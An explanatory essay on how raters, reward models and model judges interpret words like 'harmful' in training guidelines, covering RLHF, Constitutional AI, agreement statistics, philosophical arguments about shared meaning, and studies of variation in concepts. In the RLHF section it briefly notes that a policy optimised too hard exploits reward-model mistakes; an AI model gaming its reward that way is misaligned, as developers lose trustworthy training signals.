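# Shared meaning and the interpretation of natural-language guidelines by raters and reward models

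## From a written guideline to a training signal

Developers train large language models partly on judgements about their responses. A developer writes a guideline, which is an instruction or principle for judging responses, and raters, who are usually paid, compare responses under it. Guidelines rely on ordinary words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmful", and no guideline can define every word it contains, so two raters may understand "harmful" slightly differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two plausible readings of the rule "minimize harm". The narrow reading covers only physical harm, while the broad one also covers emotional harm and damage to reputation. Has the guideline failed if one rater applies the narrow reading and another applies the broad one?

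We might want a guideline to lead everyone who works under it to attach the same meaning to its words. A much weaker requirement is that they mostly choose the same responses. Training uses those choices, so it helps to know exactly what happens to them.

### From raters to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its outline is still standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, which partly measured how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote example answers to a set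 of prompts (the text users send), and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers.

For each prompt, a rater then ranked four to nine responses, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. In the last step, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score leads a policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

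This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Apart from the model answers at the start, the raters' understanding of the guideline could influence the policy only through the reward model's scores.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model's scores for them, r(A) and r(B), can be any numbers, positive or negative, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from a simpler idea, in which each response has a positive "strength" and A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) and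 dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the formula above.

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 0.5. If A leads by one point it is about 0.73, by two points 0.88, and by three points 0.95. During training, the loss for each recorded choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the model scores A two points above B, the loss is about 0.13 if the rater picked A and about 2.13 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm changes the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss, which moves the scores towards the ordering that best predicts the recorded choices.

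The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the example answers written by the contractors averaged zero), and no score marks the point where "harmful" begins. A rater's opinion about where that point lies affects the data only when it changes which of two responses the rater picks. The formula also has no term for the rater's identity. It treats choices as noisy reflections of one underlying strength per response, so a split between two people who read "harmful" differently looks the same in the training data as one person's wavering.

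### Text in, or only choices in

A conventional reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and in training it also receives information about which response the rater chose. It never receives the guideline's text, so the guideline's wording can affect the model only through the raters' choices. If a developer rewrote the whole guideline after the raters had finished, then trained the reward model on the same choices, the result would be the same model.

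A model judge works differently. It is a language model whose input includes the guideline itself, along with the prompt and the responses, and whose output is a verdict. Lambert reprints an early example of such an input, which lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth among the things to consider and warns against letting length affect the verdict. Change a word in it and the verdicts can change on the next run. (The word "conventional" is there for a reason, since some researchers have built reward models that do take written principles as an extra input.)

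When people make the choices, each of them decides what "harmful" covers, and the reward model learns from the results. When a model judge makes them, its way of applying the word is used for every comparison in the dataset. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Forty contractors will differ in how they apply the word. A single judge will vary less, but if it misreads "harmful", it may err in the same direction throughout the dataset, and more data from the same judge won't help. Lambert's rule is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measured result.

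Even so, developers turn to model judges because they cost less than human raters. According to Lambert's figures for 2026, one human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. Companies still use human data despite the difference, and they regard it as a technical advantage.

Developers increasingly narrow the room for interpretation by giving the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. For a request to suggest museum artefacts, a rubric in Lambert's book requires exactly five distinct artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Hardly anyone would disagree about what "exactly five" means. But the rubric also includes "engaging language" and "thoughtful selection", ordinary evaluative words that the judge still has to interpret.

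### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022), is the best-known case of a model judge supplying the choices. The "constitution" is a short list of principles in plain English. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that tries to help with anything and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then instructed the model to criticise each answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a set of 16, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

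The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of responses to harmful prompts. To judge each pair, a feedback model received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One of the principles was to choose the less harmful response, meaning the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probability the feedback model assigned to each option as a training target, which gave much better results than using only its choice of one option. They collected 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture. They write that the rest of the pipeline is "exactly the same as RLHF".

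The pipeline thus uses both kinds of input. The feedback model receives the principles as text, while the preference model, whose scores steer the policy during reinforcement learning, receives only the choices. Bai and colleagues describe this as distilling a language model's "interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model. Their motive was partly transparency, since anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. The list does seem to make the text of the principles transparent, but the policy learns from the feedback model's interpretation of that text, which one cannot inspect by reading the list.

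He and colleagues note that a model interprets the principle at two points in this procedure, when criticising a draft and when choosing between two responses. They object that nothing checks whether the principle applies to the case, or whether another reasonable reading would have reversed the choice. Drawing from 16 principles gives some protection. Bai and colleagues found that it made the preference model's behaviour more robust than using a single principle did, presumably because the quirks of individual wordings partly cancel out. It would not protect against a skewed reading of "harmful" that the feedback model applied to all 16.

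### What it would take to mean the same thing

The phrase "meaning slightly different things" has been loose so far, but philosophers of language have a strict version of it. If the writer of a guideline points at a transcript and tells a new rater, "That response is harmful," the sentence expresses a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) describes a classical approach in which propositions are what sentences express, what people believe, and the things that are true or false.

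We can identify the proposition an utterance expresses by asking when the utterance would be true. In *Communication and Variance*, the philosopher Martín Abreu Zavaleta defines the truth-conditional content of an utterance as the proposition P such that, necessarily, the sentence as used on that occasion is true if and only if P is true. "Necessarily" means that the sentence and P must match in truth value in every possible circumstance. If a guideline's author uses a sentence to mean that a response could injure someone physically, and a rater takes it to mean that the response could hurt someone in any way, they assign the utterance different contents. Some possible response would make one proposition true and the other false, even if no such response ever appears in the data.

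The extension of a word, a less demanding notion, is the set of cases the word actually applies to. Two words can share an extension and still differ in content. The standard example comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called animals with hearts "cordates" and animals with kidneys "renates". Suppose that every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. Then the two words apply to the same animals, yet "all cordates are renates" is a biological claim, while "all cordates are cordates" is trivial.

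Two raters can also agree on labels while interpreting a guideline differently. Suppose one treats medical advice as harmful when following it could injure the user, and another when a cautious doctor would forbid it. They might give identical labels on a thousand medical questions. That would not show that their interpretations agree on every response the policy will ever write, still less that they have the same proposition in mind. This limitation also helps the developer, because a difference in interpretation can affect the reward model only if it changes a label.

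Many philosophers have held that to understand a speaker, the audience must grasp the same proposition that the speaker expresses. Simpson (2024), in *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, describes this as the received view and notes that philosophers usually trace it to Gottlob Frege. It is also called the standard picture of communication, or the "FedEx model", in which the thought is like a parcel that arrives intact. In Abreu Zavaleta's example, Anna tells John that Carla likes to run. John takes Anna's utterance to have the content that Carla likes to run, assumes that Anna takes it the same way, and so learns what she wanted to tell him. If they assign the utterance different contents, this explanation fails.

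Although a guideline contains mostly instructions and few assertions, a rater still has to recognise what its author intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains this through Paul Grice, whose theory of meaning underlies much of this tradition. Grice held that a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, while a speaker who directs someone intends an action, and that in both cases communication succeeds when the hearer recognises the intention. To follow the instruction "choose the less harmful response", the rater therefore has to recognise which action the author intends, and that depends on what the author means by "harmful".

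Taken literally, the standard picture implies that if two raters mean different things by "harmful", at least one of them has failed to understand the guideline's author, however small the difference and however rarely it affects a choice. If Abreu Zavaleta is right that two people almost never assign an utterance exactly the same content, the picture also implies that people have misunderstood nearly every guideline ever written.

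### Measuring agreement in choices

Developers cannot observe the propositions in their raters' heads, but they can count how often the raters agree. The simplest count is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 responses as harmful or safe:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
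| Rater 1: safe | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 responses, so raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would have come about even if neither had read a word. Each rater calls 30% of the responses harmful. If both handed out their labels at random at that rate, they would both say "harmful" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both say "safe" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes an expected agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

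kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommend interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, which is often easier. These two raters disagree on 20% of the responses, a little under half of the 42% expected by chance.

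The correction matters most when one label is rare, as "harmful" often is. Suppose that in another batch of 100, each rater flags five responses, but they overlap on only one. They agree on 92 responses, so raw agreement rises to 0.92. Kappa falls to about 0.16, because two raters who each call 95% of responses safe will agree most of the time by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on each label separately for this reason. Agreement on "harmful" is 0.67 in the first batch and 0.20 in the second.

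"Chance" has more than one definition, though. If it means that each rater tosses a fair coin, expected agreement is 0.50 and the first batch scores 0.60, compared with 0.52 under Cohen's definition. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, pools the raters' labelling rates and corrects for sample size; on the first batch it differs from Cohen's kappa by less than 0.01. Figures from different studies are comparable only if they were computed the same way, and many papers on RLHF report only raw agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and called this quite high. Treating each comparison as a choice between two equally likely options gives a chance-corrected value of about 0.45.

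Kappa does not capture the pattern of the disagreements. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One calls six abnormal, and the other calls the same six and three more abnormal. All the disagreement runs in one direction, as it would if both ranked the recordings the same way but the second had a lower threshold for "abnormal". The two raters above disagreed ten times in each direction, which different thresholds on a shared ranking cannot produce.

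We also can't tell from a kappa of 0.52 why the raters differ. They may take "harmful" to cover different things. They may agree on what it covers but disagree about how much it matters compared with, for example, being useful to the person who asked, which is a difference in values. They may also make different guesses about facts. Ouyang and colleagues at one time had contractors mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the label required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Or the raters may just be inconsistent, which a researcher can easily check by giving each rater the same responses again a few weeks later and counting how often the two rounds of labels match. If each rater's labels match in only 80 cases out of 100, then inconsistency alone would produce an agreement of about 0.80 between the two raters, and agreement at that level gives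 no reason to think that they understand the guideline differently.

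## The argument that speakers rarely share exact content

The standard picture requires speaker and hearer to assign an utterance the same content, but Abreu Zavaleta argues that they almost never do. The thesis, Variance, is that for nearly every utterance, no two people share a belief about which proposition is its truth-conditional content. These beliefs are implicit, so people may be unable to state them, just as most people follow grammatical rules they couldn't write down.

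The argument, which involves no experiments, starts from the claims that a person could easily have assigned many different contents to an ordinary sentence and that two people are unlikely to settle on the same one.

### Too many candidates

Suppose Anna points at a box that she has asked John to move and says, "That box is heavy." On a popular theory of adjectives like "heavy", the sentence is true if the box is at least as heavy as a standard set by the context of the conversation. On a scale of heaviness from 0 to 1, Anna might set the standard at 0.70 and John at 0.71. They would then take the sentence to express different propositions, since a box at 0.705 would make Anna's true and John's false. Nothing about the situation favours 0.70 over 0.71, and both people could easily have settled on any of many nearby values.

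The problem extends beyond words like "heavy," whose standard shifts with the context, as it does between parcels and pianos. Abreu Zavaleta's second example, "Carla likes to run," uses a verb that philosophers don't usually regard as context-dependent. To be running and not jogging, Carla might need a pace of ten minutes per mile, or 9:58, or 10:04. People may also disagree about whether pace alone decides this, or whether the runner's age, fitness and top speed count too. Each way of distinguishing running from jogging gives the sentence a slightly different content. The same goes for any word whose application depends on where a thing falls along one or more finely graded dimensions. The dimensions needn't be continuous, and Abreu Zavaleta thinks that one with 10,000 points would be enough.

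The argument needs a second premise, that people's beliefs about content are imperfectly correlated, because a large number of candidates does not by itself make agreement unlikely. There are infinitely many numbers, yet any two people will give the same answer when asked how many days there are in a week. Abreu Zavaleta compares speakers' beliefs about content to the readings of two ordinary mercury thermometers in the same liquid, at about fifty degrees. The readings will probably be close but are very unlikely to be exactly the same, because the thermometers differ a little in calibration and in how much mercury they hold, and the liquid may be slightly warmer around one than the other. Speakers likewise differ a little in the evidence they have about a word, in how they respond to that evidence, and in what they consider relevant, so their beliefs about what an utterance means will often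 be similar but hardly ever identical.

Rough arithmetic shows that John's and Anna's cutoffs would normally match exactly only if they were almost perfectly correlated. If John's cutoff were equally likely to be any of 10,000 values, whatever Anna's was, they would match once in 10,000 conversations. If their beliefs were so closely related that John's cutoff was always one of the 100 values nearest to Anna's, with each equally likely, they would still match only once in 100 conversations.

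This reasoning doesn't support the strict wording of Variance for utterances with a large audience, though. The thesis rules out a match between any two language users, but with 10,000 equally likely values, a group of about 120 people is more likely than not to contain two who match by coincidence, as in the birthday problem. The argument does support the claim that a speaker and any given hearer will rarely match, which is all Abreu Zavaleta needs against the standard picture.

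### Vague contents

One objection is that nobody has a cutoff of 0.70 in mind. When Anna calls the box heavy, she surely means something vague, and perhaps John takes her to mean the same vague thing.

Abreu Zavaleta answers that there are also plenty of vague contents to choose from. Philosophers have no agreed theory of vague propositions, but on one approach a vague proposition is a set of precise ones. It is true if all of them are true, false if all of them are false, and otherwise indeterminate. Anna's might include every cutoff from 0.60 to 0.70, and John's every cutoff from 0.61 to 0.72. A box at 0.705 is then definitely heavy on Anna's understanding and a borderline case on John's. There can be more vague candidates than precise ones. If the eligible cutoffs are the hundredths from 0.60 to 0.80, there are 21 precise contents but 210 ranges with two different end points.

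A defender of the standard picture could still say that the ends of Anna's range are vague, so no fact settles whether her content is identical to John's. Abreu Zavaleta replies that the standard picture would then imply that people hardly ever definitely succeed in communicating, which is nearly as bad. That seems right, but it's a different conclusion from Variance, which isn't definitely true either if no fact settles whether the two contents are identical. The argument instead defeats the use of exact matches to explain everyday communication.

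### Naturalness and common ground

Anyone who rejects Variance has to explain why two people's beliefs about content should be so much more closely correlated than thermometer readings. Abreu Zavaleta thinks the most promising explanation is that the same facts shape both people's beliefs.

Perhaps the facts concern the candidate meanings themselves. Some philosophers hold that certain properties are more natural than others, and that our words refer to them more easily. The sentence "there is water in the glass" could in principle mean that the glass contains something that is water before 20 January 2185 or transparent after that date. Nobody understands it that way, and the naturalness of water would explain why. Naturalness may also explain why physicists rarely disagree about what "electron" means. But there is no natural boundary at ten minutes per mile. A preference for round numbers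 would not lead everyone to that boundary, since a runner who thinks in kilometres would know the pace as about 6:13 per kilometre. Abreu Zavaleta doubts that even "dog" and "cat" have a single most natural boundary.

Psychologists have found biases that make some interpretations come more easily than others. Children who are learning nouns tend to assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part, they give shape more weight than colour, and they expect the word to name a kind of thing rather than a relation between things. Suppose an adult shows a child a picture of a brown dog chewing a bone, points roughly at the dog's head and says, "Look! There is a dog." These biases make the child unlikely to conclude that "dog" means a dog's head, a brown thing or the act of chewing. But such biases don't help anyone choose between 10:00 and 10:04. People would need biases strong enough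 to single out one value on every dimension that matters to a word, and Abreu Zavaleta sees no other reason to think that such biases exist. So naturalness can explain why different people's interpretations cluster, which should reassure anyone worried about wild misunderstandings, but it doesn't rule out small differences.

A different proposal relies on the common ground of a conversation, which is everything the participants take for granted, take one another to take for granted, and so on. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a view on which the common ground determines the content of an assertion. This works well when Anna tells John "I like apples", because both know that "I" refers to the speaker and both take it for granted that Anna is speaking.

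Common ground explains exact matches less well for "tall". Suppose Anna and John are waiting for Carla, they see her in the distance, and Anna starts the conversation by saying "Carla is tall. I hadn't noticed it before." Nobody has mentioned a standard of tallness, and neither knows what the other knows about the heights of things out of sight, so they would have to get the standard from what they can both see. But a person who looks 1.80 metres tall to Anna may look 1.82 metres tall to John, so they will start from slightly different assumptions and arrive at slightly different standards. They would have even less to go on with "rich", "nice" or "relevant", because height is at least visible. Abreu Zavaleta doesn't object to common ground as an idealisation in linguistics, only to using it to explain exact matches. It's also hard to see how common ground would help with a word like "run",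 whose content doesn't depend on context.

This reasoning doesn't cover cases where people fix a standard by pointing at something. If Anna and John agree to call a box heavy when it weighs at least as much as the suitcase in the hall, the suitcase's actual weight sets the cutoff, however heavy the suitcase feels to either of them. They then seem to mean exactly the same thing by "heavy". People seldom make agreements like this, so these cases barely weaken a thesis about nearly every utterance. But they suggest that two people can share exact content without being very alike, provided that something outside their heads fixes that content.

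### Meanings fixed by a community

Social externalists think that this happens all the time. They hold that what a person thinks depends partly on the person's community. The best-known argument is a thought experiment by the philosopher Tyler Burge, which Sawyer (2003) sets out in three steps in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*. In the first, a competent English speaker has many true beliefs about arthritis and one false belief, that he has developed it in his thigh. He gives up the false belief when his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. In the second, we imagine the same man, with the same physical history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. In the third, we interpret the imagined case as one in which the man's word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, so he has no thoughts about arthritis. Nothing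 inside him is different, so the difference in what he thinks must come from his community.

The first step matters most for Variance. The patient and the doctor apply "arthritis" to different cases, yet they seem to be talking about the same disease. If they weren't, the patient could have replied that he meant something else by "arthritis", and the correction would not have applied to what he said. Instead, he accepts that he was wrong.

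Sawyer thinks such cases are common. Many people apply any given word slightly differently in non-central cases, and we still credit many of them with the standard concept. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" has an incomplete grasp of the concept of a sofa rather than a full grasp of some private concept. In another of Burge's thought experiments, a man who can tell sofas from other things perfectly well comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, and his theory, though bizarre, is still about sofas.

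Åsa Wikforss argued that Burge's two communities might have different theories of the same disease, in which case the patient would have the same concept in both. Sawyer answers that Burge stipulates how each community correctly uses the word, and that cases like the one he describes surely occur. Burge didn't offer the thought experiments as deductive proofs. A critic can always attribute an idiosyncratic concept to the patient, but anyone who does so consistently will have to reinterpret much of what ordinary people say.

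Many externalists have supposed that the patient shares the doctor's meaning because he defers to experts. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, argue that sharing content requires neither deference nor common beliefs. For example, people talk about tallness without difficulty even though there are no experts on it. They also imagine an anarchist who hears from a neighbour that the new baby is called Alpha, but who refuses on principle to intend to use the name as the neighbour does. When he complains that Alpha screams at night, he is still talking about that baby. They think speakers share content because of causal and historical connections between them, though they think no one should expect an exact list of the conditions.

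An externalist of this kind has a strong reply to Variance. Anna and John both believe that Anna's utterance is true just in case Carla likes to run. Each of them thinks with some mental counterpart of the English word "run", and the community gives both counterparts the same content. If Anna would draw the line at 10:00 and John at 10:04, they have different opinions about what counts as running, like the patient and doctor in the arthritis example. Their beliefs can therefore have exactly the same content without their brains being improbably similar.

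Abreu Zavaleta first objects that a community can fix the content of each of a person's internal states without fixing which of those states the person is in. Anna and John could therefore have different beliefs about the utterance simply because their brains are in different states. This objection has little force against the reply just given, which pairs each English word with one mental counterpart in each speaker. Abreu Zavaleta grants that this version has some appeal for sentences that don't depend on context, but argues against it for sentences that do. If "that box is heavy" has a single mental counterpart with a single content, then every utterance of the sentence means the same thing, whether the speaker is choosing hand luggage or hiring furniture movers. If it instead has a separate counterpart for each of 10,000 standards of heaviness, the reply doesn't explain why Anna and John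 should have picked the same one. An externalist could say that the conversation sets the standard for both of them, but would then have to explain how it sets 0.70 and not 0.71.

Externalists haven't explained how speakers could mean exactly the same thing by "heavy", but they have a serious explanation for "run", and Abreu Zavaleta doesn't refute it. Abreu Zavaleta responds that a version of Variance restricted to context-dependent sentences would be enough to refute the standard picture, and that it's then unclear what would motivate the externalist account of the remaining sentences. One possible motivation is that Burge's thought experiments are persuasive in their own right.

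### One public content, or one belief about it

Variance conflicts with the claim that speaker and hearer have the same belief about an utterance's content, but not with the claim that the utterance has a single public content. The second claim, as Abreu Zavaleta defines it, is that no utterance can have two truth-conditional contents that differ in truth value in some possible circumstance. Speaker and hearer can have different beliefs about that one content, just as thermometers can give different readings of a liquid's one temperature. If every utterance has one public content and Variance is also true, then people are slightly wrong about what nearly every utterance means.

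Burge's argument bears most directly on public content. To show that two people share a belief about what an utterance means, an externalist must also hold that both think about the utterance with mental counterparts of the same word. The standard picture depends on this shared belief, because John works out what Anna wanted to tell him from what he believes her utterance means.

Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne make a related argument. As Abreu Zavaleta summarises it, the proposition a speaker expresses depends on very fine physical details, and slightly different details would have resulted in a slightly different proposition. Their argument implies that most reports like "If Anna had spoken a second later, she would still have said that Carla likes to run" are probably false. Dorr and Hawthorne compare what one utterance expresses in different possible circumstances, whereas Abreu Zavaleta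 compares what different people believe about it in the actual one, so one could accept either conclusion without the other.

Ray Buchanan doubts that speakers always have a particular proposition in mind. In an example that Simpson retells, two friends are preparing for a house party and one of them says, "Every beer is in the bucket." The speaker doesn't mean every beer in the world, but may not have decided between every beer they bought for the party and every beer in the house. If the speaker had no particular proposition in mind, the hearer can't recover it. Abreu Zavaleta assumes for simplicity that speakers do have definite beliefs about content and argues that hearers will have different ones. Buchanan's argument doesn't need that assumption, so it is relevant even to readers who find precise cutoffs psychologically unrealistic.

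### Must communication involve shared content?

Theories of communication still commonly require shared content. Goodman's chapter in the 2025 collection *Sharing Thoughts* distinguishes three families of these theories. According to *Critical Notice*, a review of the collection, all three require speaker and hearer to share at least referential content, roughly what their words pick out in the world, but they differ on what else is necessary. Adding finer distinctions doesn't avoid the problem raised by Variance, because two people who disagree about the circumstances in which a sentence is true can't share any finer-grained content that settles those circumstances.

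Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, among the firmest defenders of shared content, have used it to argue against other theories. In *Relevance Theory and Shared Content*, Cappelen and Lepore (2007) criticize relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication. In this account, the words of an utterance supply only part of the speaker's meaning, and the hearer infers the rest. Braseth (2010), in *Relevance Theory and the Problem of Content Sharing*, reconstructs their argument as follows. If relevance theory were right, hearers would almost never end up with the content that the speaker wanted to communicate. But people evidently do share content, so the theory must be wrong.

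Abreu Zavaleta starts from a similar thought but draws the opposite conclusion. People almost never share exact content, yet they evidently communicate, so communication can't require it. The choice between these positions depends on how good the evidence for exact sharing is. People's success in following directions, settling disputes and reporting what others said is excellent evidence that they understand one another, but it doesn't show that they share exact content, because close contents would be enough. Wedgwood (2007), in *Shared assumptions*, makes a related criticism of Cappelen and Lepore, arguing that their evidence concerns what people communicate by uttering a sentence on an occasion, which speaker and hearer don't have to share perfectly.

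As Braseth presents their view, Cappelen and Lepore hold that what people share is a minimal proposition, which the rules of the language alone determine for each sentence. If they are right that few words depend on context, apart from obvious cases such as "I" and "now", then "heavy" doesn't, and Abreu Zavaleta's objection to the externalist reply loses its best example. Combining minimal propositions with the externalism that Cappelen and Deutsch defend may be the most promising defence of exact sharing. But its defenders would have to explain what it is for a box to be heavy by no particular standard, and why anyone would want to communicate that.

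### The case of "harmful"

Abreu Zavaleta writes about assertions and does not discuss rating guidelines. But the argument extends easily to instructions, because whether a rater has followed "mark harmful responses" depends on what "harmful" covers.

Whether a response is harmful depends on how bad the possible injury is, how likely it is, how many people it could affect, whether they accepted the risk, and whether the user could have found the same information elsewhere. Even ten settings for each of these five dimensions give 100,000 combinations. Two raters who rank all responses alike from least to most harmful may still have a cutoff difference, where they draw the line for "harmful" at different points, as Anna and John do with the box. Raters may also have a weighting difference, where one gives more weight to physical injury and the other to humiliation, so they can rank the same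 two responses in opposite orders.

It's hard to see what would make their interpretations match exactly. Harm has no obvious natural boundary, and there is less common ground than in a conversation, since a rater may never meet the guideline's writer. Unlike Anna, the writer can spell out the standard. That helps, but a definition of harm will probably contain words like "serious", "likely" or "vulnerable", each of which also has many possible meanings.

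If the externalists are right, the author and the raters share the concept of harm, and when one rater counts damage to reputation as harm and the other doesn't, one of them is mistaken. When a developer defines "harmful" for a project, the project becomes something like a small linguistic community, and a rater who overlooks the definition is like Burge's patient, who believed he had arthritis in his thigh until his doctor corrected him. But people who share a concept can still apply it differently, so raters can go on choosing different responses, and the reward model learns from those choices whether or not externalism is true. A developer can therefore expect some disagreement without settling the philosophical question, although the answer affects whether a rater who disagrees has misunderstood the guideline's author or is wrong about harm.

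Variance also doesn't show how much disagreement a developer should expect. Imagine responses spread evenly along a scale of harm from 0 to 1, and two raters who rank them identically. If their cutoffs are 0.70 and 0.71, they will label one response in 100 differently. With cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.7001, they will differ on one in 10,000, and might work together for months without noticing. With cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.70, they will differ on 30 in 100. Variance is equally consistent with all three pairs. The argument relies on candidates that are "extremely similar", so it mainly gives us reason to expect tiny mismatches, though it doesn't rule out large ones. Finding out how large they are requires studying how people use words, and for some everyday words the differences are far from tiny. In an experiment that Simpson describes, Dutch speakers coloured in the arm on a drawing of a human body,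 and only half of them included the hand.

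## How much word meanings vary between people

The arm drawings come from *Can nomenclature for the body be explained by embodiment theories?* (Majid and Van Staden, 2015), which compared speakers of Dutch, Japanese and Indonesian. The study used a method from *Body colouring task* (Van Staden and Majid, 2006) for recording which areas of the body a word covers. *Patterns of semantic variation differ across body parts* (Huisman, van Hout and Majid, 2021) reports that only one Japanese speaker included the hand when colouring in *ude*, the usual translation of "arm". Words for the eye, nose and forehead varied much less between languages. The researchers were mainly interested in differences between languages, but the split among the Dutch speakers matters more here because it shows that two people who grew up with the same language can disagree about whether a tattoo on the hand is a tattoo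 on the arm.

People also differ in how they use colour words. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* describes an experiment in which native speakers of American English named 330 colour samples using only 11 basic colour words. They all gave the same name to just 31% of the samples, though this is a strict test because a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. Some of the disagreements arise because people put the cutoff between two colours in different places, so one person reliably calls a sample yellow and another reliably calls it orange.

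### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to estimate how many versions of a concept exist in a population and to find out whether people know about the variation. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States; half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of nine other animals or politicians, twice each. For each pair, the person chose the one more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

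Participants repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but average agreement between people was 50%. If people disagreed only because their own answers were inconsistent, agreement between them would also have been about 88%, so inconsistency can't explain most of the disagreement.

The 50% figure is probably not a raw agreement rate. Marti and colleagues take it to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, and they give a range of 33% to 62% for individual concepts. But on a question with two options, random pairs match at least about half the time, however opinion is split. With about 90 people per target, a raw rate of 33% is impossible. If the researchers corrected for chance, the comparable figure for self-consistency would be about 76%, not 88%. People would still agree with themselves much more than with one another, but the gap would be smaller.

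### Separating concepts from noise

People may disagree because they fall into a few groups, each with its own concept, or because everyone is a little different from everyone else. To find out which, Marti and colleagues used a clustering model. They wrote each person's answers as a list of 36 zeros and ones and looked for the best way to sort the lists into groups. Putting everyone in one group is simple but explains the answers badly. Adding groups improves the fit, which becomes perfect when each person has a separate group, but by then nothing has been simplified.

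The preference for fewer groups comes from a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, in which people arrive one at a time and choose a table. Their chance of joining an occupied table is proportional to the number of people already there. With the researchers' setting, the 50th person to arrive has a 1 in 50 chance of starting a new table, before the model uses anyone's answers.

The model also needs to know how much two people with the same concept should differ. Within a group, each question has some probability that a member picks the first option. The researchers didn't know these probabilities, so they averaged over a distribution of possible values, whose shape depends on a single number, α. Two members of a group then give the same answer with probability

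(1 + α) / (1 + 2α)

Marti and colleagues set α to 0.16, which makes the probability that two members of the same group agree on a question 1.16 / 1.32 ≈ 0.88. This is also the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. In effect, people share a concept if they agree with one another about as often as each of them agrees with themselves. Two members of the same group will differ on about four of the 36 questions. If two people differ on 15, the model will probably put them in different groups.

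This method depends on an accurate estimate of the noise, which the researchers may have set too low, at least for some words. Participants answered both rounds in one session and may have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The researchers also used the same noise level for every word. In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) asked 485 people to choose the colour they associated with various words, and then to do it again. Individuals' two choices tended to be further apart for words on which people differed more from one another (the correlation was 0.81). If the same is true of judgements about animals and politicians, the clustering model will have counted some inconsistency in individuals' answers as extra concepts.

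With those cautions, the researchers used the model to find between 5 and 13 concepts for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They then used a formula from ecology to estimate how many a larger sample would reveal. An ecologist who has caught many species only once has probably missed others. Similarly, if many groups have only one member, the sample has probably missed other concepts. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 concepts per word.

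To measure how often people differ, Marti and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen people would have the same concept of a word. Counting concepts isn't enough, because a word could have ten while nine people in ten share one of them. The chance was about 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians, so for every politician, two people were more likely to have different concepts than the same one. The researchers think even these figures overstate how much people share, since 36 questions can't detect every difference.

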